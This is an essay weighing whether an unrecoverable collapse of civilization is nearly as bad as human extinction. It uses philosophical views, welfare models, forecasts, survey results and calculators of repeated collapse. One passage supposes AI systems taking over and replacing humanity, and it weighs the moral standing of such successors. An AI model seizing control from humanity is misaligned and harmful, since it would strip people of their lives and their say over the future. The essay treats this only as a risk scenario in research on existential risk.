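The reasoning goes back to a comparison in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk*, which accompanies a podcast interview, describes his three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit expected most people to see the greatest difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, since nearly all the deaths occur in that step. He thought the difference between killing 99% and killing everyone was far greater, because killing everyone ends a history that might otherwise go on for a billion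 years.

In his comparison, Parfit assumes that the surviving 1%, or 80 million people in 2022, might recover. If they could never rebuild, the 99% war would also destroy most of the future, making it much closer to extinction than to peace. By his reasoning, extinction is therefore far worse than a recoverable collapse but only slightly worse than an unrecoverable one.

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, estimates that there could be at least 10¹⁶ future lives even if nobody ever leaves Earth. This assumes that a billion people at a time live for a century each and that the planet stays habitable for a billion years. On these numbers, lowering the chance of losing that future by a millionth of a percentage point would save 100 million lives on average. Bostrom suggests as a rule of thumb that people who want to do good should maximize the probability of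 an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. The rule treats extinction and permanent collapse alike, as does Ord's definition.

The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and government minister Andrew Leigh, expresses the idea as a formula for social welfare:

*W* = expected value of ∫ e^(−ρ*t*) × *u*(*c*ₜ) × *S*ₜ d*t*

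Here *c*ₜ is consumption at time *t*, *u* is the well-being it brings, and ρ is the discount rate on future well-being. *S*ₜ is 1 while humanity survives and 0 after extinction. Leigh allows that a catastrophe could belong in the same category as extinction if it rules out recovery forever, since "the future ends" in both cases. In his formula, however, a collapse leaves *S*ₜ at 1 and lowers consumption. How close it comes to being as bad as extinction depends on how much well-being is left, and for how many people.

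### The lives that remain

A collapsed world could contain a great many lives. If people live for 40 years on average and their numbers hold steady, the total over a million years is

population × 1,000,000 ÷ 40.

A population of one million would add up to 25 billion lives, about a fifth of the nearly 120 billion people born so far. Nine hundred million farmers, the example used earlier for the GDP clause, would add up to 22.5 trillion, almost 190 times the number born so far. More than 99% of all the people who ever lived would then have been born after the collapse. (The earlier figure of 26 trillion assumed 35-year lives.)

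These totals are still small next to 10¹⁶. The 25 billion lives are 1 in 400,000 of Bostrom's figure, and the 22.5 trillion are about 1 in 440. But this sets a collapse of a million years against a civilization of a billion years. If the farmers also lasted a billion years, they would make 2.25 × 10¹⁶ lives, more than twice Bostrom's figure. Part of the reason is that their lives are shorter, so years of life are a fairer measure:

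| Future that the collapse prevents | Years of life in it | Share kept by 1 million people for a million years | Share kept by 900 million farmers for a million years | Share kept by 900 million farmers for a billion years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion people on Earth for a billion years | 10¹⁸ | 0.0001% | 0.09% | 90% |
| 8 billion people on Earth for a billion years | 8 × 10¹⁸ | 0.00001% | 0.01% | 11% |
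| Settlement of other star systems | 10³⁴ | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |

The last row uses Bostrom's lower estimate for biological humans who spread as far as they can through the universe.

The claim that little remains therefore holds for a world of one million people, but for a world of several hundred million it needs a further assumption. One possibility is that the farmers would die out long before the civilization they replaced would have. At an extinction rate of one in a million per year, they would last a million years on average, which corresponds to the middle columns. Another is that the lost civilization would have spread into space, in which case no number of farmers on one planet would come close to matching it.

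A third possibility is that the farmers' lives are much worse. Let *w* be the value of a year in a farmer's life compared with a year in the civilization that never fell. If both last equally long, the farmers keep 90% × *w* of the value in the table's first row and 11% × *w* in the second. The collapse would meet Greaves's 90% standard for an existential catastrophe if *w* were below about 0.11 when the alternative is a billion people, or below about 0.89 when it is eight billion. In international surveys that ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, the averages in the poorest countries are roughly half those in the richest. If *w* were one half, the collapse would clearly meet the standard when the alternative is eight billion people, but fall well short when it is one billion.

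### What a million years of delay would cost

If Earth had a billion habitable years left when civilization collapsed, and recovery took a million years, 99.9% of those habitable years would still remain.

Bostrom made a related calculation in 2003 about settling space. Every year that humanity delays, stars burn without anyone using their energy, so even a short delay wastes an astronomical number of possible lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, and people can realistically change the date of settlement only by years or decades. He concluded that for a utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Ten million years is 1% of a billion, so the risk reduction and the delay balance out if the future lasts a billion years, and the risk reduction is worth more if the future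 lasts longer.

Ord estimates an even smaller loss. The expansion of the universe carries some galaxies out of our reach every year, but the yearly loss is only about one part in five billion. A million years of delay would reduce what humanity could reach by 0.02%.

On this reasoning, a collapse followed by full recovery after a million years would be a very small loss compared with extinction, even though it would meet FRI's definition. The risk of extinction before recovery matters more than the delay itself. If that risk were one in a million per year, humanity would have a 63% chance of dying out within those million years, an expected loss hundreds of times greater than the loss from the delay.

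A defender of the argument can also reply that such a long failure to recover would be strong evidence that recovery is impossible. Suppose that, when civilization falls, there is a 95% chance that recovery takes 10,000 years on average, a 4% chance that it takes a million years on average, and a 1% chance that something blocks it forever. After a million years without recovery, the fast case is almost ruled out, because it had only an e⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of lasting that long. The slow case had a 37% chance and the blocked case a 100% chance. Combined with the starting probabilities, these figures give about a 60% probability for the slow case and 40% for the blocked case.

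Even in the slow case, extinction could come before recovery. If each has a yearly chance of one in a million, recovery comes first half the time. The survivors' descendants would therefore have about a 30% chance of ever recovering, and the expected loss at that point would be around 70% of the future.

The reply is convincing for most collapses that would meet FRI's definition, especially since many would meet it through later extinction. It is weaker if the obstacle to recovery, such as a long period of extreme heat, would end naturally, because a million years without recovery would then be little evidence about the chances afterward.

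### Whether the far future holds most of the value

Extinction and unrecoverable collapse are enormous losses only if civilization would otherwise have had a long future. The philosopher David Thorstad challenges that assumption in an article for the Oxford Uehiro Centre, a research center for practical ethics. Many people who want to reduce existential risk also think the risk is high. Thorstad points out that if it stays high, humanity probably won't last long enough for the future to be astronomically valuable.

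In his model, *r* is the risk of existential catastrophe in each century, *v* is the value of one century, and an intervention lowers this century's risk by a fraction *f*.

1. The intervention raises the chance of surviving this century by *f* × *r*.
2. If every century is equally valuable, surviving this one gives access to centuries worth *v*/*r* on average. The intervention is therefore worth *f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.
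3. If the centuries improve steadily, with values *v*, 2*v*, 3*v* and so on, survival gives access to *v*/*r*² on average. The intervention is then worth *fv*/*r*.

If the risk is 20% per century, even removing all of this century's risk would be worth only five times the value of the present century on the more optimistic assumption. Thorstad considers this significant but not astronomical.

Under this model, a collapse into farming can be far better than extinction, and better even than continued progress. If a civilization of eight billion people faces a 20% risk every century and its centuries are equally valuable, it can expect about 4 trillion years of human life once it survives the current century's danger. Nine hundred million farmers who face only natural dangers, at one in a million per year, can expect 900 trillion. Even if one year in the richer civilization were worth ten years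 on the farm, the collapsed world would contain over 20 times as much value.

Few people would accept that conclusion, and defenders of the original argument don't need to, because they expect the risk to fall. Ord calls for action to end a period of escalating risk and safeguard the future, which implies that humanity could become much safer. If the risk fell to one in a million per century, civilization could expect to last 100 million years. At eight billion people, that would be about 900 times as many years of life as the farmers could expect. Thorstad doubts there is good evidence that the risk will fall that far and stay that low. The argument that unrecoverable collapse is nearly as bad as extinction therefore depends on optimism about safety in later centuries, even when its defenders are pessimistic about this one.

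The far future also counts for little if later well-being matters less. At a discount rate of 1% a year, everything after the first thousand years would make up less than 0.005% of the total value of a steady future. Economists often use rates of 3% to 5%, but these make more sense for income than for lives. According to the Australian Treasury lecture, a 5% rate would make one person's life today worth more than eight billion lives 500 years from now. Most philosophers who write about the long-term future reject such discounts.

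In *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, Beckstead raises the subtler possibility that each additional period of human flourishing adds less value than the one before. For example, someone might think the first ten thousand years of a flourishing civilization matter more than ten thousand years near the end of a billion. On this view, extinction and permanent collapse would still be worse than a temporary setback, but by less than the number of future lives lost suggests.

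### Other ethical views

So far the comparison has mostly used the total view, on which the best outcome is the one with the most well-being. Not everyone accepts that creating extra happy people makes the world better.

On a strict person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, and people who never exist lose nothing. The million years then hardly matter. Extinction would kill the 8 billion people of 2022, and a sudden fall to one million survivors would kill 99.99% as many, so the two outcomes are again nearly equally bad, but because of the deaths rather than the lost future. If 900 million people survived, the death toll would be 89% of extinction's. If the population instead shrank because people chose to have fewer children, neither outcome would have to involve any early deaths, and both would be much less bad on this view.

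A person-affecting view can still justify large efforts to prevent both outcomes. According to the Australian Treasury lecture, the economist Charles Jones calculated how much people should spend to reduce the existential risk from AI if they give future generations no weight. His baseline answer was more than 8% of GDP per year, and some less extreme assumptions gave 1%.

On average views, the value of an outcome depends on people's average well-being, regardless of how many people there are. A collapse can therefore be worse than extinction. Suppose that the 120 billion people born so far had an average well-being of 3 on some scale, that the farmers have 2, and that a thriving future would raise the average for all of history to 8. Extinction now would leave the average at 3, five points below what was possible. The collapse would add so many farmers that the average would fall to about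 2, six points below. On this view the collapse is 20% worse than extinction, even if every farmer is glad to be alive. Many philosophers consider this kind of result a strong objection to average views.

Critical-level views count a new life as an improvement only if its well-being is above a certain level. If the level is 3, each farmer with a well-being of 2 subtracts one point from the value of the world, and each farmer with a well-being of 4 adds one. The 22.5 trillion farmers could make the collapse either worse or better than extinction. The effect would be small, though, if the lost future were as large as Bostrom supposes. With 10¹⁶ people at a well-being of 8, that future would be worth 50,000 trillion points, so the farmers would change the loss by less than 0.05%.

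The gap could be much larger on views that give special weight to suffering. If a third of the farmers died in childhood, 7.5 trillion children would die in the collapsed world, most from causes that medicine could prevent in 2022. Baum and colleagues note that, under ethical theories of this kind, the survival and growth of the human population could even be bad if it greatly increased suffering. Anyone who holds such a theory might prefer extinction to a long collapse. They might also fear a large future in space more than a collapse, because more people could suffer in it.

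Animals complicate the comparison. Baum and colleagues cite an estimate that people slaughtered 68 billion animals for food in 2012, many of them raised in factory farms. A collapse would end factory farming about as surely as extinction would. A researcher named O'Brien, cited in the Australian Treasury lecture, argues that most wild animals may suffer more than they flourish, and that future humans may learn to help them. After a permanent collapse, subsistence farmers could do very little to help, so on this argument the collapse would be nearly as bad for wild animals as extinction.

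The strongest case against near-equality comes from views on which humanity's survival matters in itself. Baum and colleagues mention theories on which humanity's survival and flourishing matter, but not the size of its population or the well-being of each person. For someone who cares most that humans still exist, a million survivors would preserve most of what matters, at least while they survived. Someone who also cares about flourishing would think a great deal had been lost, but much less than everything.

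An unrecoverable collapse would destroy less of human culture than extinction. Survivors would keep some languages, stories and religions, whereas extinction would leave no one to read Homer or speak Quechua. However, a million people could not keep most of the world's 7,000 or so languages alive, and after thousands of years their descendants might know nothing about us, though they would have created new cultures. A long collapse could therefore be nearly as bad as extinction if we value our particular achievements, but it is much less bad if we value the fact that people go on making music and telling stories.

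### What might replace humanity

If humans went extinct, another intelligent species could conceivably evolve, since Earth has perhaps a billion habitable years left and our line split from that of chimpanzees only six or seven million years ago. Bostrom considers this far from certain, particularly if the disaster also killed our closest relatives. He adds that such a species might not have the qualities we value.

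The possibility that another species would eventually build a civilization makes extinction slightly less bad, and could in principle make it better than an unrecoverable collapse. Suppose there is a 10% chance that another species would build a civilization as good as ours could have been. Extinction would then lose 90% of the expected value. If humans instead survived in a collapsed state for the rest of Earth's habitable time, they might occupy the same niche and prevent such a species from evolving, in which case nearly 100% would be lost. Humans are unlikely to survive that long at the extinction rates discussed earlier. If they died out after a million years, another species would have almost as much time to evolve as if they had died out at once.

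In AI scenarios, humanity's replacement might already exist. Baum and colleagues use "human civilization" for any civilization that traces back to the people alive today, including one led by robots or other human-made artificial beings. If AI systems took over and then did science, made art and settled other planets, their civilization would count as human under this definition.

Whether it would be a consolation for AI successors to outlast humanity depends mainly on whether they have moral standing, that is, whether what happens to them matters for their own sake. Many philosophers think moral standing requires sentience, the capacity to have good or bad experiences, and there is no agreed test for whether an AI system is sentient. If the successors had no experiences, a galaxy full of their factories might have no value in itself. If they were sentient and flourished, most of the future's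 value on the total view might survive. If they were sentient and miserable, the outcome could be far worse than an empty planet.

The moral standing of AI successors affects how bad an AI takeover is, but it has less effect on how collapse compares with extinction. Suppose that AI successors would achieve 60% of the value that humanity could have achieved. The loss is then 40% if all humans die, and almost exactly 40% if a million humans survive in a reserve. The comparison matters more if the AI systems disappear too, because extinction would then leave no successors, while survivors of a collapse could have descendants.

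None of this makes up for the deaths of people alive today, who would have a strong complaint against being killed even if their killers led wonderful lives. Someone who values humanity in particular might also think a flourishing AI civilization is no substitute for it, and so care a great deal about the survivors in the reserve.

### Whose idea of a good future

The argument that unrecoverable collapse is nearly as bad as extinction depends on a view about what humanity would lose. *Extinction of the human species* reports that Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who study existential risk, criticize the futures Bostrom describes as desirable. They say that these futures owe much to transhumanism, the idea that people should use technology to go beyond the limits of human biology, and that most people in the world probably don't share this ideal. Beard and Torres (2024) give some history that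 supports the first point, tracing the earliest phase of the field to an explicitly transhumanist and techno-utopian worldview, and the next to longtermism, an ethical view concerned with creating as much value as possible.

One reply is that a collapse would also destroy many things that nearly everyone wants, transhumanist or not, such as vaccines, clean water and a good chance that their children will grow up. Another is that Bostrom's definition refers only to "desirable" development and leaves open what is desirable.

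The reply gives a reason to fear collapse, but as the table above shows, it doesn't establish that collapse is nearly as bad as extinction. If the best future has trillions of people or digital minds filling the galaxy, 900 million farmers would preserve almost none of that value. If the best future has a billion people living well on Earth, the farmers could preserve a substantial share of it. People with modest hopes for the future therefore have more reason to distinguish between collapse and extinction.

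Cremer and Kemp also warn that such high stakes could be used to justify extreme measures, such as a preemptive war or authoritarian rule. If lowering the risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth as much as saving 100 million lives, a leader could claim that a war that killed 50 million people was justified as long as it lowered the risk by that much. Including collapse might increase the danger, because governments could present many more threats as possible causes of collapse than of extinction.

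Defenders of the argument have some good answers to this. Nobody can measure a change in existential risk of a millionth of a percentage point, and a large war or a worldwide dictatorship could easily raise that risk by far more. Most ethical views also forbid killing millions of people for a slightly better chance of a good outcome. A claim about how bad an outcome would be doesn't settle what anyone may do to prevent it. But the warning is about how people with power might use the argument, and they may not be careful with it.

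Other critics say that focusing on lost future lives distracts from catastrophes that are already happening, especially to marginalized and Indigenous peoples. According to one estimate in the same review, epidemics brought by European colonists killed 90% of the Indigenous population of the Americas. Many of those peoples have already been through a collapse, and their descendants may see more value in surviving a catastrophe than a count of lost future lives would reflect.

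### What the public thinks

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested Parfit's guess about ordinary people. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's people, and one that kills everyone. The researchers chose 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked no catastrophe as best and everyone dying as worst then judged which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% and 100% dying. The researchers counted those who chose the second as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

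The main samples were 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States and 196 students at the University of Oxford. A further 71 people had named the reduction of existential risk as their most important cause. The researchers divided each sample at random among different versions of the question:

| Version of the question | Britain | United States | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
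|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain version | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| A reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Survival leads to a utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The percentages are the shares who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who gave the expected ranking. Parfit was right that most people's first reaction would be to disagree with him. On the plain version, only about a fifth of the general public found extinction uniquely bad.

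Participants read in the reminder that humanity could recover from a catastrophe that killed many people and still have a long future, as long as it did not go extinct. The reminder roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad, which suggests that many people had not thought about the future at all when they answered. The zebra and sterilization versions also raised the share, presumably because they made the immediate suffering less vivid, though the effect of sterilization was not statistically significant in the American sample.

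The utopia version had the largest effect, but it also came close to being a leading question. It described a very long future for survivors that was "better than today in every conceivable way", without war, crime or depression. In the smaller American survey that began the project, the 183 participants on average expected the future to be only slightly better than the present. Those who expected a better future also tended to consider extinction worse. Participants were close to neutral on whether the world improves when a happy person comes into existence, the question that divides the total view from person-affecting views.

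Schubert and colleagues did not ask about a collapse without recovery, but their results suggest that many people would consider it close to extinction, for different reasons. Participants who focused on the deaths already placed a catastrophe that kills 80% of people closer to extinction than to no catastrophe. Those who focused on the future placed it closer to no catastrophe because the survivors could recover, so they should change their answer if recovery were impossible. A survey could test this by adding a fourth outcome in which 80% die and the rest never rebuild.

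People may also object to extinction for reasons that don't apply equally to collapse. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, surveyed people in the United States and China. In each sample, 66% to 70% said extinction within the next hundred years would be bad, 7% to 9% said it would be good, and the rest said neither. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die. Survivors of a collapse might preserve some of that progress, and there would still be future generations to protect.

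People's concern about extinction has limits. When 251 Americans ranked eight goals for society, reducing the risk of extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. In another experiment, participants were asked how likely extinction would have to be for preventing it to become the top priority. The median answer was 20%, compared with 9.5% among participants who were first asked the same question about the death of everyone in a city of one million. Answering the city question first did not change how participants weighed extinction against other problems when they had to choose.

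## How much weight a reversible collapse deserves

People deciding today how much to spend on preventing a collapse cannot know whether it would be permanent, and neither could its survivors. For practical decisions, the loss is therefore an average over the futures in which civilization recovers and those in which it never does.

Let *r* be the chance of recovery, which in this section means a return to industrial technology and not just to an output above FRI's threshold. Let *q* be the expected value of the future after recovery, divided by the expected value of the future if there had been no collapse. If a world that never recovers counts as worth nothing, the long-term loss from a collapse, as a share of the loss from extinction, is

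1 − *r* × *q*.

The table uses 95% for *r*, MacAskill's rough figure for survivors who still have coal:

| Value of the recovered future (*q*) | Long-term loss compared with extinction | How many times as likely as extinction a collapse must be to carry equal weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | −4.5%, a gain | – |
| 1 | 5% | 20 |
| 0.8 | 24% | About 4 |
| 0.5 | 52.5% | About 2 |

The last column is each loss multiplied by its probability. If a collapse causes 5% of the long-term loss that extinction would but is 20 times as probable, the two have the same expected long-term loss. A collapse improves the long-term outlook only if *q* is greater than 1 ÷ *r*, or about 1.05 here. None of these figures include the people the disaster kills.

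Forecasts give a rough idea of the real ratio. In the median forecasts from FRI's 2022 tournament, superforecasters considered a disaster that kills over a tenth of humanity but leaves survivors about 8 times as likely as extinction. Such disasters would carry the same total weight as extinction if their average long-term loss were 12.5% as large. The experts' ratio was only 2.3, which would require an average loss of 43%. Both averages would have to include many disasters that never bring down civilization. If only a quarter of the disasters caused a collapse, the superforecasters' ratio would fall to 2, and a collapse would have to be half as bad as extinction on average.

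### The case for worrying about both

*The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks* (Beckstead, 2015) compares extinction with disasters that kill hundreds of millions of people, to explain why Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, worked on both. Beckstead argues that it would be a mistake to concentrate almost entirely on extinction, even if only the long-term future mattered. For nearly every cause he knows of, a disaster with survivors is much more likely than extinction. He thinks full recovery from such a disaster is significantly more likely than not, but not certain. Multiplying the probability of the disaster by the probability that recovery fails, he guesses that the total long-term risk from the two kinds of disaster is roughly comparable.

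Beckstead gives no numbers, and the conclusion is sensitive to them. If *r* × *q* were 0.99, survivable disasters would have to be 100 times as likely as extinction to matter equally. His main reason for not assuming a number that high is that we know too little to justify it. The First World War, the 1918 flu and the Second World War probably each killed under 5% of the world's people. The Black Death killed a far larger share, but it came before the rapid progress of recent centuries, so it shows little about whether that progress would survive a similar shock. He compares humanity to a sapling whose caretaker has never grown a tree and can't be confident that cutting off 40% of its branches would leave its final height unchanged.

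In *How Worlds Collapse*, which includes Haydn Belfield's chapter "Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk", archaeologists and historians examine societies that collapsed or narrowly avoided it. One case is the end of the Bronze Age in the eastern Mediterranean, around 1177 BC. Greece lost its palaces and its writing, and for about four centuries hardly anyone there could read. The Greeks then borrowed an alphabet from the Phoenicians that was much easier to learn than their old script, and the society that grew up with it was very different from the one that had fallen. A recovered civilization can therefore be better in some ways than its predecessor. But the Greeks relied on a neighbor that still had writing, and after a worldwide collapse no neighbor would have kept what the others lost.

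### Why the second civilization might be worse

A society could regain steam engines and still never regain modern science. Beckstead asked several historians whether technological progress was inevitable. David Christian thought its broadest features were, and noted that four regions with little contact developed along similar lines. Joel Mokyr disagreed, arguing that Europe's industrial revolution needed an unusual scientific culture in which people valued experiments, questioned authority and wanted discoveries to be useful. Without that culture, he thought, no country would have developed antibiotics, computers or nuclear reactors. If Mokyr is right, a catastrophe that mainly hit the few places with strong research institutions could leave a world that recovers in the sense of *r* but then stagnates, with a very low *q*.

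Values could change too. Beckstead counts democracy, religious tolerance, the abolition of slavery and women's equality among the gains of the last few centuries, and he suspects that historians understand the causes of these gains even less well than the causes of technological progress. After a disaster, an authoritarian power might dominate the world, or war between states might become common again. He mentions that tens of thousands of people worked on the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons program, and a more violent world with better technology could run larger programs. Luke Kemp's chapter in *How Worlds Collapse* traces the fragility of past societies to inequality and rulers who extract wealth from everyone else, so if survivors rebuilt such a system, it might also be prone to collapse.

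The new civilization would also have to pass through the age of nuclear and biological weapons again, possibly with fewer resources, and eventually decide whether and how to build advanced AI. Beckstead considers misaligned AI a much greater danger if less capable scientists develop it under an authoritarian government in a violent world.

### Why it might be better

Beckstead also lists arguments on the other side. People who had lived through one catastrophe might prepare better for the next. A successor civilization might avoid harms that modern civilization does, such as those to animals and the environment. A disaster might set back industry more than it set back science and social progress, so that people would be wiser by the time they reached the most dangerous inventions.

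He doesn't think these outweigh the dangers. People often learn narrow lessons from disasters. Advocates of pandemic preparation still cite the 1918 flu, but it did little to make anyone careful with nuclear weapons. He also doubts that extra decades before AI arrives would help much, since it is hard to prepare for a technology that is still too far away for people to see what it will look like. This argument is weaker for a long delay, because a civilization that took an extra thousand years to reach AI could develop better ways of governing itself without spending that time preparing for AI.

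The value of a second approach to AI depends on how dangerous the first one is. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of destroying humanity's future, the concerned group's median in FRI's 2023 study, and other risks are the same in both civilizations. If the second civilization avoided the danger completely, *q* would be 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25. If it faced twice the danger, *q* would be 0.6 ÷ 0.8, or 0.75. At the skeptics' 0.12%, either change would barely affect *q*. The people most worried about AI therefore have the most reason to think a delay could help, and also the most reason to fear a second attempt under worse conditions.

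More recent work on the quality of the future widens the plausible range of *q*. In *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays, MacAskill argues that people concerned with the long term have focused too much on whether humanity survives and too little on how good its future would be. In one of his examples, humanity has an 80% chance of survival but the surviving future achieves only 10% of what it could, so the expected value is 8% of the best possible. Guaranteeing survival would raise it to 10%, whereas making the surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain 36 times as large.

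If our own future is likely to achieve only 10% of what is possible, a recovered civilization could do as well without being wonderful. One that achieved 12% would have a *q* of 1.2, and one that achieved 8% would have a *q* of 0.8. These differences are small next to the roughly 90% that both would miss, and nobody can say with confidence whether *q* would be above or below 1. MacAskill also argues that the first societies with advanced AI may be able to lock in their values and institutions for a very long time. If so, a collapse would matter less for the centuries of delay than for its effect on who builds such systems and what they believe.

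A *q* above one is a poor reason to welcome a collapse, because the deaths would be certain, while the long-term gain in the first table is 4.5% and depends on a guess.

### Models of repeated collapse

Sasha Cooper's *Two tools for rethinking existential risk* (2024) presents two calculators that allow for civilization collapsing more than once. Civilization can move between being preindustrial, industrial, in a "time of perils" when it can destroy itself but lives on only one planet, or spread over several planets. It ends up either extinct or interstellar, and the user supplies the probability of each move. Cooper assumes that nearly all value lies in an interstellar future, and that even a billion good years on Earth count for almost nothing by comparison. The harm done by a collapse is therefore the drop it causes in the chance of reaching an interstellar future.

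| Estimate | Chance of becoming interstellar from here | Loss after a fall to preindustrial technology | Loss after a fall to early industrial technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper, simple calculator | 52% | 56% | 48% |
| Cooper, full calculator, pessimistic | 38% | 44% | 35% |
| Cooper, full calculator, optimistic | 70% | 17% | 2% |
| David Denkenberger, full calculator | 62% | 27% | 9% |

Each loss is a share of the loss from extinction. Cooper considers the pessimistic estimate closer to a best guess than the optimistic one. Denkenberger co-founded ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a global disaster.

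The 56% comes from the inputs to the simple calculator. A preindustrial world has an 85% chance of industrializing, and an industrial world then has a 98% chance of reaching its own time of perils, so *r* is about 83%. From there, its chance of becoming interstellar is 28%, compared with our 52%, so *q* is about 0.53. If *q* were 1, the loss would be only 17%, so most of the estimated loss comes after recovery. Cooper gives later civilizations a 22% chance of extinction during a time of perils and a 64% chance of falling back to industrial or preindustrial technology, compared with 7% and 21% for our own time of perils.

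Five other people supplied inputs for the simple calculator, some of which were quick guesses. These inputs give losses between 2% and 96%. The most optimistic person gives each stage of recovery a 99% chance, while the most pessimistic gives an industrial society a 50% chance of dying out before it reaches a time of perils, and almost no chance of getting safely through one. Because the range is so wide, the calculators are more useful for finding where people disagree than for setting a budget, and Cooper warns against taking any single result too seriously.

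Cooper's later essay *Fruit picking as an existential risk* (2025) explains why a second time of perils might be harder. Each civilization uses the resources that are easiest to reach, as apple pickers start with the lowest branches, and the next one has to climb higher. Scrap metal would make up for some of this, but Cooper estimates that much of it would corrode into thinly scattered particles within about 500 years. If *a* is the yearly risk of collapse and *N* is the number of years until civilization is safe, its chance of getting through without a collapse is

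(1 − *a*)ᴺ.

In the most optimistic case, the whole passage takes 120 years. It began with the first nuclear weapons in 1945, so we have completed 80 years and have 40 left. At a yearly risk of 0.1%, our chance of completing it is 96%. A recovered civilization would have to start from the beginning. If scarcer resources slowed its progress by a factor of 16, it would need 1,920 years and its chance would be 15%. Cooper concludes that the collapse would be (96 − 15) ÷ 96, or about 0.84, times as bad as extinction.

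The same formula gives *q* for other cases, counting only the second civilization's first attempt:

| Yearly risk of collapse | As fast as ours | 1.4 times as slow | 4 times as slow | 16 times as slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.15 |
| 0.3% | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.27 | Under 0.01 |
| 1.6% | 0.28 | 0.12 | Under 0.01 | Under 0.01 |

Even in the first column, where resources are no obstacle, *q* is below one, because a civilization recovering from collapse would have to get through the 80 dangerous years we have already survived. If the yearly risk is high, having to repeat those years is a considerable loss.

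The 1.6% comes mostly from Cold War near misses. Cooper multiplies a two-thirds chance that the Cuban missile crisis would end without nuclear war, a 70% chance that at least one of three officers on a Soviet submarine would refuse to launch, and a 75% chance that a later Soviet false alarm would not lead to an attack. The result is a 35% chance of having avoided nuclear war so far, or a risk of about 1.3% a year, which Cooper raises to 1.6% to allow for other dangers. The submarine incident was part of the missile crisis, so the calculation may count some of the danger twice. The columns on the right also assume that a society developing 16 times as slowly would face the same danger every year for almost two thousand years. Such a society might take longer to build its weapons, or find a stable way to control them.

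Neither model treats AI separately, although Cooper recognizes that it doesn't fit the pattern of nuclear weapons, which threaten civilization every year for as long as they exist. Advanced AI seems more likely to quickly cause extinction or make civilization secure, unless it turns out to be just another powerful tool. If it makes civilization secure, a long time of perils may never happen, and the models overstate the harm from a collapse after AI arrives. A collapse before then could still do great harm.

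### Competing priorities

Baum and colleagues consider what someone who values all well-being equally, whenever it occurs, should prioritize. Preventing extinction comes first if extinction is the only thing that could change humanity's long-term path, which in the formula means that *r* × *q* is close to one. Preventing major catastrophes deserves priority if they too would do lasting damage. Improving lives in the near term comes first if the long-term path will be the same whatever we do, or if nobody understands it well enough to steer it.

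Cooper has the impression that many, perhaps most, people who focus on the long term hold the first view. One commenter on the later essay also remained more confident that extinction matters most, and doubted that preventing other catastrophes could compete with preventing an AI disaster. Cooper replied that a yearly collapse risk of 1% to 2% adds up to roughly 10% to 33% over 10 to 20 years. If a collapse reduced the chance of a great future by a tenth, this risk would be as bad as a 1% to 3.3% risk of extinction. That range is far above the skeptics' forecast for AI in FRI's study and far below the concerned group's, although those forecasts run to 2100. The right priority therefore depends on beliefs about AI as much as on beliefs about recovery.

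Whether a collapse is reversible matters little to people who rank disasters by present deaths and suffering. If a collapse kills 90% of humanity and is 20 times as likely as extinction, it accounts for 18 times as many expected deaths, whatever happens afterward. Some people who care about the far future also prefer to help people now. An early essay published by Open Philanthropy argues that even someone who gives future generations enormous weight has good reason to consider nearer and more certain ways of doing good, because the benefits of helping now also spread over time.

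### Grain, refuges and books

Suppose that a collapse has a 10% chance of happening this century, with *r* at 0.95 and *q* at 0.8. A change of one percentage point is then worth very different amounts depending on where it occurs:

| Improvement | Share of the future's expected value saved |
|---|---|
| Extinction becomes one point less likely | 1% |
| Collapse becomes one point less likely | 0.24% |
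| Recovery after a collapse becomes one point more likely | 0.08% |
| The recovered future becomes one point better (*q* rises to 0.81) | 0.095% |

The table leaves out costs, which could reverse the order. Spending on recovery would be the better investment if each dollar raised the odds of recovery by 13 points for every point that a dollar spent on prevention took off the risk of extinction.

Food reserves mainly affect the second row, because they give people time to adapt before hunger brings down governments. World grain stocks usually cover only three or four months of consumption, while a nuclear winter could ruin harvests for several years. Reserves would therefore have to last until people could switch to other foods. Reserves appeal most to people who rank disasters by deaths, since they save lives even when civilization isn't in danger. Someone focused on extinction would give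 them much less weight, because a famine would almost certainly leave survivors anyway.

Refuges, such as stocked bunkers and remote settlements, can protect only a tiny share of humanity, so they hardly change the death toll. But they could prevent extinction in an engineered pandemic, and they could preserve skills that help with recovery.

The value of stored knowledge depends almost entirely on the long-term case. Ladish (2020) expects most collapses to end in full recovery within a few decades to a couple of centuries, and considers archives useful but less important than help for surviving states, which have resources and infrastructure that individuals lack. If recovery is that likely, archives can add little to *r*. They might raise *q* more, by preserving the history of failed governments and dangerous research as well as instructions for making steel. Ladish is uncertain how dangerous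 a recovered civilization would be, and suggests that efforts to improve it may be competitive with other ways of reducing risk. An archive could also do harm by helping survivors develop AI or biological weapons before they had institutions to control them.

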